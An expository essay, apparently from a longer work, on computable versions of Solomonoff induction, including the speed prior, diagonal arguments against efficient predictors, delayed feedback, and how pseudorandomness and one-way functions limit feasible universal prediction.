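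His evidence for the postulate is modest. In the lecture he points out that most data on a personal computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, and very few took days. But people rarely start computations that they cannot wait for, so the files on their computers are weak evidence about weather or the stars. The pattern also doesn't favour 1/t over other declining curves, such as 1/t² or 1/√t. In *The New AI* he suggests, more ambitiously, that a very short program could compute every computable universe, including ours, by running all programs in turn and dividing its time among them. This would give slow histories a smaller share of the output, but few people would accept a speculation about cosmology just to justify a method of prediction.

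In the lecture, Schmidhuber infers from this belief that the universe will not become many times older than it is now, that large-scale general-purpose quantum computing will not work well, and that apparently random events such as beta decay come from a fast pseudorandom generator that nobody has found yet. Someone who only wanted a computable prior might not expect these consequences, and anyone who considers them unlikely has a reason to reject the postulate, at least as a claim about the whole universe.

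If nothing is truly random and every sequence comes from a deterministic program, the missing guarantee for random sources matters less, because the bound for fixed sequences is enough for Schmidhuber's prior. But that bound includes twice the program's length, so if the generator and its seed take a million bits to describe, it allows two million bits of log loss, plus the time penalty. On shorter records the predictor may treat the data as noise, and no guarantee has been proved for how it handles noise.

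Some errors in the postulate do little harm. Schmidhuber argues that the speed prior still predicts well if the source runs an inefficient program or uses a different computer, because the prior dominates the resulting distribution. This covers a source somewhat slower than the postulate implies, but not one whose running time grows exponentially.

The belief also affects how much one should expect to gain from further computation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study whether a longer search is likely to find a shorter program for the same data. They compare three priors and call the speed prior the most conservative, since it treats the best compression found so far as final. Someone who actually believes this prior therefore has little reason to buy a faster computer to look for explanations that take longer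 to compute.

The speed prior offers little convenience. It removes the arbitrary limit and is computable, but its algorithms take at least exponential time in the worst case, and Vovk's predictor needs far less computation if one is willing to fix the limits. The frequentist case for the speed prior depends least on contested beliefs. The error bound for a 100-bit program that takes n² steps is the same whether or not slow programs are improbable, and one does not have to guess the exponent in advance.

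## How long the predictor itself must run

A time limit caps the running time of each program and a speed prior discounts slow ones, but neither reduces the number of programs. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of at most 100 bits, so running each for t steps takes about 2.5 × 10^30 · t steps. With t = 1,000 and a computer that performs 10^15 steps per second, a single prediction would take about 80 billion years, nearly six times the age of the universe. Later predictions take less computation because the predictor can drop a program as soon as it prints a wrong bit, but the predictor still has to run every program up to that point.

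By the usual standards of complexity theory, this predictor is efficient. If the length limit stays at 100 bits and t(n) is n², the time for each prediction is also proportional to n², and the factor of 10^30 counts as a constant. A more useful standard requires the predictor's running time to be polynomial in both the length of the source's program and the source's running time. A predictor that met this standard by taking (100 · t)² steps would need 10^10 steps in this example, or ten microseconds.

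Whether such a predictor can exist is related to whether P equals NP. NP problems have solutions that are quick to check but may be hard to find. Finding a short program that prints the data within t steps is one of them, since checking a candidate takes only t steps. If P equals NP, every NP problem can be solved quickly, and Hirahara and Nanashima point out that a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction would then be easy to run. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP, but fast prediction might be possible even if it does not.

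### A sequence that defeats its predictor

One limit on the predictor's speed can be proved without any unproven assumption. In 1963 Hilary Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic by arguing that an ideal method should be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern, but that no method can do both. Tom Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter *Solomonoff Induction* proves that no method can do both, using the same construction that earlier showed M is uncomputable. In this construction, a program runs the predictor and always prints a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half.

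Counting the steps in this construction shows how long a computable predictor must run. If a predictor takes n² steps to predict the nth bit, the program that contradicts it must run it once for every bit, so it takes about n³/3 steps to print n bits. The program's total is likewise polynomial for any other polynomial-time predictor, so no such predictor can succeed on every sequence that a program can print in polynomial time.

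Filan and colleagues use this argument to prove that nobody can compute either speed prior in polynomial time, even approximately. Suppose someone could compute their variant to within 1% in n² steps per bit, and a 1,000-bit program used this method to find the less probable next bit and print it every time. The program would print a million bits in about 3 × 10^17 steps, so the variant's total log loss could be at most 1,000 + 58 bits. But the variant would give each bit a probability of at most about 0.505, so its total loss would be at least 985,000 bits. The same contradiction arises for any polynomial once the sequence is long enough.

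The diagonal argument shows that a predictor must be slower than some of the sources it can handle, but it may not have to be much slower. The argument allows a predictor that takes n⁴ steps to succeed on every source that takes n² steps, and Vovk's predictor for limits fixed in advance is of this kind. The argument therefore cannot explain a factor of 10^30.

Replacing a fixed computable predictor with better and better approximations to M does not easily avoid the argument, because M(x) can be approximated from below but, as Sterkenburg shows, M's predictions cannot. Suppose we could approximate the predicted probability of a 1 from below. We search for a run of 1s after which the approximation exceeds one half. Such a run must exist, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and M learns it. We print that run followed by a 0, then repeat the search and printing indefinitely.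 The resulting sequence is computable, so M's predictions must converge to the correct bits. But M favours a 1 every time a 0 comes, which is a contradiction.

A predictor has to stop approximating at some point and announce a probability. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, nobody can follow the procedure.

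### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that Solomonoff induction depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that nobody can compute its prior. Defenders answer the first objection by appealing to convergence and the second by appealing to approximations. Neth argues that they cannot give both replies, because computable approximations need not converge.

One of his examples starts with a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half. If ties go to 0, the sequence that contradicts it is an infinite sequence of zeros. The predictor gives the first n zeros a probability of 2^-n, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Another computable predictor may give that sequence a probability of one. If the data are all zeros, the two predictors' probabilities will differ on every bit.

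Agreeing on a machine does not solve the problem, because people can still approximate the same prior in different ways. Suppose Ben runs each program for 1,000 steps and a colleague with a faster computer runs the same programs for two billion steps each. Her class includes all of his programs, so if the source is one of his, both learn to predict it and end up agreeing. If the source is a slow program that only she can run, she learns to predict it and he may not. Ben can discover this by comparing their losses. If they use different machines, it is possible that neither class includes the other, and each person may do better on some sources.

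One reply is that Ben's prior is the Solomonoff prior itself, and he uses his computer only to approximate it, much as we use 3.14 to approximate pi. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. The comparison with pi is also misleading, because we know that 3.14 is within 0.002 of pi, while Ben has no general way to find out how far his 2/7 is from the Solomonoff probability.

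A subjective Bayesian can accept Neth's conclusion. If a prior expresses a person's own assumptions about the world, it is no surprise that people with different assumptions may never agree. Neth says his argument creates no new problem for this view and counts only against the claim that some prior is universal or objective. The argument also does not affect the regret bounds, which compare each approximation with the programs in its own class.

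### When answers arrive late

The bounds so far assume that the predictor learns each bit before it predicts the next. This holds when the predictor forecasts observations, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. But some questions are about the results of long computations, and a predictor may have to give a probability long before anyone can finish the computation. Researchers who study this problem, called logical uncertainty, distinguish three settings by how soon the answers become available.

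Suppose the predictor has about A(n)² steps for question n and competes with programs that take about A(n) steps, where A grows very fast. In the easiest setting, the answer to question n takes at most A(n+1) steps to compute. The predictor cannot compute that answer in time, but it can compute all the earlier ones. For example, if A(n) = 2^(3^n), the predictor has about 1.8 × 10^16 steps for question 3. The answer to question 3 may take 2.4 × 10^24 steps, which is far too many, but the answer to question 2 takes at most 134 million steps. This is close to ordinary sequence prediction, except that the predictor has to use part of its time to find out whether its earlier predictions were right.

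In a harder setting, every computation finishes eventually but may take much longer than A(n+1) steps. The predictor may then have to answer thousands of further questions before it learns the answer to an early one, and until then a program that has been wrong every time keeps its weight. Suppose one of 2^101 programs is always right. A majority vote with immediate feedback makes at most 101 mistakes. If every answer arrives 1,000 questions late, we can run 1,001 separate votes and give each one every 1,001st question. Each vote then gets its feedback before its next question, but the bound on the total rises to about 101,000 mistakes. This bound grows without limit if the delays do.

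In the hardest setting, some computations never finish, and we judge the predictor only on those that do. Mathematics is the main example. A computer can search for a proof or disproof of each statement, but the search never ends if the statement is independent of the axioms. In general, the predictor cannot determine whether a search that is still running will ever finish.

### Pseudorandom sources

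Prediction can be infeasible even when feedback is immediate and the source is fast and in the predictor's class. The clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips.

Suppose the generator's code takes 500 bits and its seed takes 128. If the length limit allows this 628-bit program, the time-limited mixture makes at most 628 mistakes. It does better if the generator is known and only the seed is unknown. Its predictions are then roughly random for about the first 128 bits. By that point usually only the correct seed still fits the data, so almost all later predictions are correct.

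An efficient predictor cannot do this if the generator is secure. Suppose one guessed 51% of a million bits correctly for a typical seed. On a million real coin flips, any predictor gets about 500,000 right, with a standard deviation of 500, so a score of 510,000 would be 20 standard deviations above the mean. Counting the correct guesses would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, and the generator would not be secure. Trying all the seeds would work, but there are 3.4 × 10^38 of them. At 10^15 seeds per second, this would take about 10^16 years.

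A secure pseudorandom generator is a more serious obstacle than the diagonal argument. The sequence in that argument contradicts one particular predictor, and a somewhat slower predictor may predict it easily. But every efficient predictor fails to predict the generator's output for nearly all seeds. For any single seed, some fast program predicts the sequence perfectly because it has the seed built in. That program is one of the mixture's hypotheses, but it is hard to find among the others.

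Secure pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and most of modern cryptography depends on the belief that one-way functions exist. Goldberg and colleagues accordingly describe the most general learning problems as intractable under cryptographic conjectures, but add that more restricted problems are more likely to have efficient algorithms. Encrypted messages are designed to resemble pseudorandom strings, but weather data need not resemble them. The result therefore rules out a single efficient method that works for every fast source, but not efficient methods for the sources people most want to predict.

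### If one-way functions do not exist

Conversely, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) prove in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* that if there are no one-way functions, a polynomial-time algorithm can carry out a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. "Pessiland" is the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist, so we have neither fast algorithms nor cryptography. Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested in 1990 that prediction would be feasible in this case, but did not publish the details.

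We can treat the universal machine as a function from random programs to outputs. To predict how a string x continues, we could draw a random program from those whose output begins with x and keep running it. Drawing such a program means working backwards from an output to an input. If one-way functions do not exist, we can do this efficiently for typical outputs of any fast function, including this one. We can then repeat the draw to estimate how often each continuation occurs.

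Hirahara and Nanashima apply their method to a problem in which Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages while an eavesdropper, Eve, tries to predict the next message. Alice and Bob can change their behaviour as they go. An earlier algorithm by Naor and Rothblum worked only if Eve knew the programs that Alice and Bob were running. The new one works without this knowledge and needs fewer messages. For a secret of s bits, predictions within epsilon of the true probabilities and a failure rate of delta, the number of messages falls from the order of s/(epsilon⁴ · delta²) to s/(epsilon² · delta). With a 128-bit secret and epsilon and delta both at 0.1, this is a reduction from 128 million to 128,000, ignoring constants.

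They also prove that several kinds of learning are feasible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. In that case, Eve can learn to predict the messages, a learner can imitate an unknown distribution from independent samples, and another can find a rule that predicts labels almost as well as the best available rule. If one-way functions do exist, all these tasks are infeasible in general.

These guarantees hold on average when an efficient process chooses the secret. For an individual string, the running time grows exponentially with its computational depth, the number of extra bits needed to describe the string when time is limited. Depth is measured as −log2 Q^t(x) − K(x), where Q^t is the time-bounded universal distribution. Efficient processes rarely produce deep strings. If t is a million, the chance of a depth above 50 bits is at most about one in a billion, again ignoring constants.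 But this kind of guarantee is weaker than the frequentist one, which holds for each source separately.

### Predicting with a measure of compressibility

In their 2025 paper, Hirahara and Nanashima make a stronger assumption and obtain a guarantee for each source. The source can be any randomised program of s bits that prints a sequence of n-bit symbols within t steps. The predictor knows s, n and t but not the program. Before each symbol, it must produce a random guess whose distribution is within epsilon of the true one, meaning that the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most epsilon. It may fail in at most a fraction delta of rounds, on average over the source's randomness.

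These results assume that a fast algorithm can estimate how compressible a string x is. The estimate must be at least K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. It can exceed K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, only by a small error that grows with the logarithm of x's length. Any estimate in this range is acceptable, even if K(x) and K^t(x) are far apart. Such an algorithm exists if NP problems are easy on average, so the assumption is weaker than P = NP.

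Given this estimator, the predictor runs in time polynomial in t. The number of rounds it needs depends on whether it knows in advance how long the sequence will be. The example uses s = 100, n = 1 and epsilon = delta = 0.1, and ignores constants and logarithmic factors:

| Case | Rounds needed, up to constants | Example | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | s/epsilon² + s/delta | 11,000 | unlimited |
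| Length known in advance | s/(epsilon² · delta) | 100,000 | t to a power of order 1/delta |
| Length unknown | s · n²/(epsilon⁶ · delta⁵) | 10^13 | polynomial in t |

For a fixed delta, the method that is given the length needs only a constant factor more rounds than the lower bound, but it is not practical. If the exponent in its running time were exactly 1/delta and t were a million, it would take 10^60 steps, whereas brute force with 100-bit programs takes about 2.5 × 10^36. Its running time does not grow exponentially with s, so it eventually becomes faster than brute force, but only for much longer programs.

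Surprisingly, an estimate of compressibility is enough for prediction. Knowing that a string has a short description does not reveal the description, a gap that Goldberg and colleagues discuss at length. To predict the next symbol from description lengths, we would also have to add up the weights of every possible continuation of the sequence, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. As the factoring example showed, description lengths under a time limit also may not add up as they do without one. Hirahara and Nanashima's proof uses the estimator to establish a version of this additive rule, and a second algorithm then makes the predictions reliable in more of the rounds.

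The assumption is false if secure pseudorandom generators exist. A fast 628-bit program can produce a million bits of output from the generator described above, so the estimate for that output would be only slightly above 628. For a million coin flips, the estimate would almost certainly be close to a million. The estimator would therefore break the generator by distinguishing its output from coin flips. Anyone who trusts modern cryptography should expect that no such estimator exists. The theorem shows that universal prediction is no harder than measuring compressibility, but it does not show that universal prediction is feasible.

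#### An equivalence that needs no assumption

The same paper also contains a result that does not depend on any unproven assumption. Suppose a process generates N bits, and we divide them into short blocks and encode each block using the time-bounded universal distribution, given all the earlier blocks. Hirahara and Nanashima call the process compressible if the expected total code length is at most its entropy plus epsilon · N bits. They prove that, for every fixed level of accuracy, a process has an efficient next-bit predictor exactly when it is compressible in this way.

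A fair coin satisfies the condition even though its tosses can't be compressed, because a million tosses already have a million bits of entropy. The output of the pseudorandom generator with a random seed does not satisfy it. That output has at most 128 bits of entropy, so with epsilon = 0.01 an efficient code would have to compress a million bits to about 10,100. If the generator is secure, an efficient code needs nearly a million bits.

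Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a family of predictors that does not depend on the process. If any efficient predictor succeeds on the process, so does a member of this family. One could in principle run these predictors today, but the two concede they may be too slow to be practical. A simple method of the same general kind illustrates why. To predict the next few bits, we run random programs that can read the whole record so far and count how often they output each continuation. This works if a useful rule is short, but a rule that takes 100 bits to describe turns up only about once in 2^100 programs. Like brute-force search, the method takes polynomial time for a rule of fixed length, but that time grows exponentially with the length.

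The equivalence covers single bits, or blocks of a fixed length, at a fixed accuracy. Whether it extends to longer blocks is an open problem. One motivation for the result was Blier and Ollivier's 2018 observation that deep learning models compress their training data well, even when the total includes the model's size. The theorem explains why good compression of this kind and good prediction should go together, but it does not show that the data people care about are compressible.

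### Predicting labels without predicting the inputs

Some prediction problems remain feasible even if secure generators exist, because the predictor does not have to predict all of its data. The learner that Voitovych and colleagues study, for example, predicts only the label of each input. Suppose the inputs are pseudorandom numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if the number is above a fixed threshold. Nobody can efficiently predict the next number, but after a few hundred examples the learner can estimate the threshold closely enough that it rarely mislabels an input.

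Even thresholds cannot be learned if an adversary chooses the inputs. The adversary always picks a number between the largest one labelled 0 and the smallest one labelled 1, so the earlier labels never determine the next one, and the learner can be wrong half the time forever. Standard learning theory avoids this by assuming that the inputs are independent. Voitovych and colleagues instead rely on their time limit for the process that generates the inputs. The inputs can then depend on each other in any way, and a single algorithm learns under all processes that meet the limit.

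They need several further assumptions. The labelling rule, which comes from a known class, must hold without exception and cannot change in response to the inputs or the learner's guesses. The learner also needs a subroutine that finds a rule in the class consistent with any set of labelled examples. The class must have a small VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds this is 1, since no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. The running time grows at least as fast as T^d, where T is the number of rounds and d is the VC dimension. For a million rounds and a dimension of 3, T^d is 10^18 steps.

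The requirement that the rule always be right is hard to relax. The learner draws complete input sequences from a simulator, which in the general result is a universal distribution over fast processes. If no rule in the class is always right, these samples are not enough to guarantee a low error rate relative to the best rule, even when the simulator is perfect and the VC dimension is 1.

The guarantee improves if the learner can also sample continuations of the inputs it has already seen. Over T rounds, it then makes at most on the order of √(d · T · (1 + D)) more mistakes than the best rule, even if that rule is sometimes wrong. Here D is the relative entropy from the true process to the simulator. With a million rounds, d = 1 and D = 100, this is about 10,000 extra mistakes, or 1% of the rounds. For the same T and D, the earlier bound for complete sequences was about five million, which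 is worthless because it exceeds the number of rounds.

If one-way functions exist, though, this is infeasible for the universal distribution. Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 method does it when there are no such functions. Someone who believes in one-way functions therefore has to choose between a very general simulator with a weak guarantee and a more specific one with a strong guarantee. Voitovych and colleagues show that the second option can work for linear dynamical systems, in which each state is a fixed linear function of the previous one plus random noise. A learner can sample continuations of these systems efficiently even without knowing their coefficients.

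### A weaker guarantee that might be feasible

Another possible response is to drop the requirement for a bound that no efficient predictor could meet. M's bound grows by one bit for each bit of the source's description, whether that bit belongs to a simple rule or an arbitrary seed. The two are very different for an efficient predictor, because finding a random seed is like guessing a password, where a partly correct guess gives no sign of being closer.

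This comparison has led to the conjecture that an efficient predictor could achieve a useful regret bound for a time-limited Solomonoff prior if the bound included a penalty for the difficulty of finding such information. The penalty would grow exponentially with the length of the arbitrary part of a description, but much more slowly with the length of the rest. A source with 10 arbitrary bits might add a penalty on the order of 1,000, while one with a 128-bit seed would add about 3.4 × 10^38. The bound for the second source would be useless on any realistic amount of data, as it should be if no efficient predictor can do better than chance on that source.

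If each sequence comes with a fresh random seed, no amount of data about other sequences helps predict a new one. The true distribution is easy to sample from but hard to predict, so the conjecture would have to measure a source's complexity by how hard it is to predict. By that measure, a pseudorandom source with a random seed is extremely complex, and failing to predict it would not violate the bound.

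The main evidence for the conjecture is that pseudorandomness seems to be the only obstacle. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can compute time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity for typical strings. This evidence is fairly weak because it concerns typical strings, while a regret bound must hold for every source. Hirahara and Nanashima's later theorem holds for every source, but it assumes an estimator that works on every string.

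The conjecture also lacks a precise statement, because it depends on a time-limited definition of the structured part of a description. Algorithmic statistics has a measure without a time limit, called sophistication, but nobody has settled on a time-limited version. The definition has to separate structure from arbitrary choices. A 300-bit program may consist of a recognisable rule with a few adjustable numbers, or of 300 arbitrary choices, like the digits of a password, and a predictor given only the program's output may have no quick way to distinguish the two cases.
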